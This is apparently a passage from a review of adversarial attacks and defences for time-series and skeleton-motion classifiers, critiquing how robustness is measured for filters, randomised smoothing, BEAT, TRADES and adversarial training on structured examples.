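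Fink and colleagues therefore put normalisation and padding inside the model before computing gradients. Because both monitors respond to the same beam, their noise model lets the two signals move together by up to 0.10 standard deviations, but independently by only 0.02. The table shows the share of 296 test windows on which PGD failed to change the prediction, first as reported by the attack software and then after a check against the real pipeline. Foolbox and ART are widely used software libraries for such tests.

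| Attack set-up | Library | Reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preprocessing and noise model | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full preprocessing and noise model | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their clean values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding also open to attack | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Normalised input attacked directly | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

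The direct attack appeared to fool the classifier almost every time, but most of its examples were impossible inputs. Checking the examples afterwards removes these false successes but doesn't find the valid ones that the attack missed. When the attack can change the padding, the checked figure of 91.9% is eight percentage points more optimistic than the result from the full set-up in the same library.

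The two libraries' results differ by 4.4 points, or 13 windows, on what should be the same attack with the same settings, so a gap of this size between two papers may reflect only their software. The check also seems to have been looser than the noise model. When the attack could move the two signals independently by the full amount, the figure fell to 66.9%, and all the attack's examples still passed the check. A stricter evaluation would enforce the shared component in the check too, and would count a window as robust only if no attack succeeded on it. The resulting figure would still be an upper limit, because a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

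A comparison of two attacks should use the same clips, preprocessing and definition of success for both. Each attack should have its own tuned step size and run until more iterations stop improving its results. Plotting success rate against a separate measure of visible change is fairer than comparing the attacks at a single perturbation budget, because attacks with equal budgets can differ greatly in how visibly they change a motion.

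### A filter that stops only the sawtooth

The cheapest defence for a sequence model is to smooth its input. A simple filter replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. It changes the clean reach by less than 0.5 mm at 30 frames per second, but its effect on a perturbation depends on how fast the perturbation varies:

| Perturbation at 30 frames per second | Share that passes the filter |
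|---|---|
| Changes sign every frame | 0% |
| Changes sign every two frames | 50% |
| Sways 3.75 times per second | 85% |
| Sways once per second | 99% |
| Constant shift | 100% |

Testing the filter only against I-FGSM would show little about how well it handles the slow drifts that control attacks produce or the smooth changes of a diffusion attack. I-FGSM might produce mostly sawtooth noise, and a tester who saw the filter remove it might conclude, without enough evidence, that the model is robust.

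It would also overestimate the protection against I-FGSM. Suppose the filter comes before the model in the five-frame example, with end values repeated at the edges, and the model's gradient for the filtered series is 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. An attack that ignores the filter adds 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. Filtering reduces these changes to 0.05 in each of the first and last frames and zero in the others, so the linearised loss rises by 0.015 instead of 0.09.

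An attacker who knows about the filter backpropagates through it. The gradient becomes 0.125, 0.075, 0.075, 0 and 0.025, so the sign step raises frames 1, 2, 3 and 5 by the same amount and leaves frame 4 unchanged. The loss rises by 0.03, twice as much as in the first test. The defence still helps, but less than the first test suggested, and the successful perturbation is now smoother. Testing a defence therefore requires an attack designed against it, because an old attack measures only how well the defence handles mistakes that a new attacker wouldn't make.

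Shuffling video frames has a similar gap. The defence by Hwang and colleagues works by separating each perturbation from the moment for which the attack computed it, but shuffling does not alter a perturbation that is the same in every frame. Such static perturbations fooled the undefended models most of the time, so they are an obvious next test for the defence.

### Randomised smoothing and BEAT

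Randomised smoothing adds independent random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the model predicts most often. If the model predicts that class with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the returned class provably stays the same for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers both smooth and jagged perturbations.

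The guarantee is hard to make large enough for a long sequence. In the skeleton clip with 5,250 coordinates, moving every coordinate by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.01 × √5,250 = 0.72. With p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so σ has to be 0.31, or 31 times the change in each coordinate. Noise of that size would hide most of the movement the recogniser needs. Smoothing with less noise can still help in practice, but the benefit can then be measured only with attacks.

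Those attacks have to average their gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Chang and colleagues used it to nearly double SMART's success rate against the style classifier, but variation in bone length also rose from 4.0 to 32.6 and foot skating from 0.119 to 0.306. The defence was therefore much worse at preserving labels than it first appeared, but it did force SMART to make more conspicuous changes. Results from such a test need to include both success rate and motion quality.

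BEAT's added Bayesian layers are meant to model clean data, adversarial data and the classifier together. Diao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BEAT is highly robust against attacks with full access to the model. In their own benchmark, it appears less robust when the attacker has a network of the same type. The table shows how often examples made on an undefended ST-GCN fooled an ST-GCN defended by BEAT or by TRADES, the benchmark's adversarial training method.

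| Dataset | Attack | TRADES | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | MI-FGSM | 3.95% | 96.45% |
| HDM05 | SMART | 2.81% | 80.13% |
| HDM05 | TASAR | 3.92% | 92.19% |
| NTU60 | MI-FGSM | 16.05% | 95.83% |
| NTU60 | SMART | 12.50% | 73.95% |
| NTU60 | TASAR | 12.50% | 97.98% |

This is probably because the defended model still contains the original network, so a perturbation that corrupts the network's output also corrupts the Bayesian part's input. BEAT looked better when the surrogate had a different design.

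The low figures for TRADES don't prove that it is robust. TRADES trains the network's weights differently, so the undefended surrogate's gradients may not match those of the TRADES model. An attack computed on the TRADES model itself would be a harder test of TRADES, and one that averages over BEAT's random draws would be a harder test of BEAT.

### Does training on structured examples help more?

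Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

An attack supplies δ during training, so the choice of attack determines what the model learns to resist. Belkhouja and colleagues argue that attacks limited by Euclidean distance can change an example's true class, so the model learns from wrong labels. They trained convolutional networks on examples from DTW-AR, their time-warping attack, and compared them with networks trained on randomly warped series. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the last two columns measured on DTW-AR's examples.

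| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, DTW-AR training | Attacked, random-warp training | Attacked, DTW-AR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 | 29 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | 95 | 98 | 26 | 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 96 | 43 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 75 | 20 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 | 52 | 92 |

Training on structured examples raised clean accuracy on four datasets and left it unchanged on the fifth. Training on examples from FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered it on at least one dataset in each case. This favours structured examples, although the researchers kept the FGSM and PGD budgets below 1 to avoid changing the class, which may have weakened those methods' training examples.

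The robustness figures are less reliable because Belkhouja and colleagues tested the defended network on examples that had fooled the undefended one and didn't run the attack again. The 82% to 99% therefore shows resistance to old examples, which is much easier to achieve than resistance to a new attack on the defended network.

Some of the figures are also suspiciously good. On AtrialFibrillation, the defended network correctly classified 82% of attacked series but only 42% of clean ones, although an attack should make classification harder. One possible cause is label leakage, in which the attack leaves a trace that depends on the original class and the network learns to recognise it. The group gives label leakage as a reason for keeping the FGSM and PGD budgets small. Testing with an attack that wasn't used in training would show whether the network had learned anything more general.

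Plain adversarial training gives some protection against warped examples. DTW-AR's examples fooled recurrent networks with ordinary training in 65% to 98% of cases, and those trained on PGD examples in 55% to 93%. The two kinds of example also seem to complement each other. Belkhouja and colleagues got the best results by training on a mixture. They got the worst by training only on warped examples that the attack had pushed away from the original in Euclidean distance, because this left out the nearby examples that ordinary attacks find.

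The BASAR experiments on skeletons also favoured structured examples for clean accuracy, at least with ST-GCN.

Two other papers report gains from adversarial training on sequences, but neither settles the comparison. Fink and colleagues trained their existing classifier further on PGD examples that followed their noise model. The share of windows that resisted the attack rose from 79.4% to 86.2% at the standard noise level and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice that level. Accuracy on clean data rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of about one window. They did not train a second classifier on unstructured noise, so it is unknown whether the structure itself helped.

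In *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2023) identified nine people by gait from lidar recordings. They had too few recordings to perturb, so they trained a generator to produce new skeleton clips that fool the classifier, and added those clips to the training data. Robustness to FGSM, PGD, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM attacks rose by 6.7 to 13.5 percentage points.

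Much of this gain may come from better classification. Zalameda and colleagues count every misclassified clip as a successful attack, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, and clean accuracy rose from 66.5% to 71.5%. A second classifier, already trained with ordinary synthetic clips, provides better evidence of a gain in robustness, because its clean accuracy rose by only half a point while its robustness against the same four attacks rose by 5 to 11 points. Each clip has only three frames, enough for a single acceleration value per joint, so these results are weak evidence about longer movements.

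A direct comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary PGD examples and the other on temporally structured ones. Both would get the same number of examples, the same amount of computation and perturbations of equal Euclidean length. The tester would then generate new examples against each copy using both attacks and a third that neither copy had seen. If the copy trained on structured examples does better only against structured attacks, it has learned to resist that kind of change, which may be enough where physical limits rule out the others. If it also does better against the third attack, structured training has made the model more robust in general.
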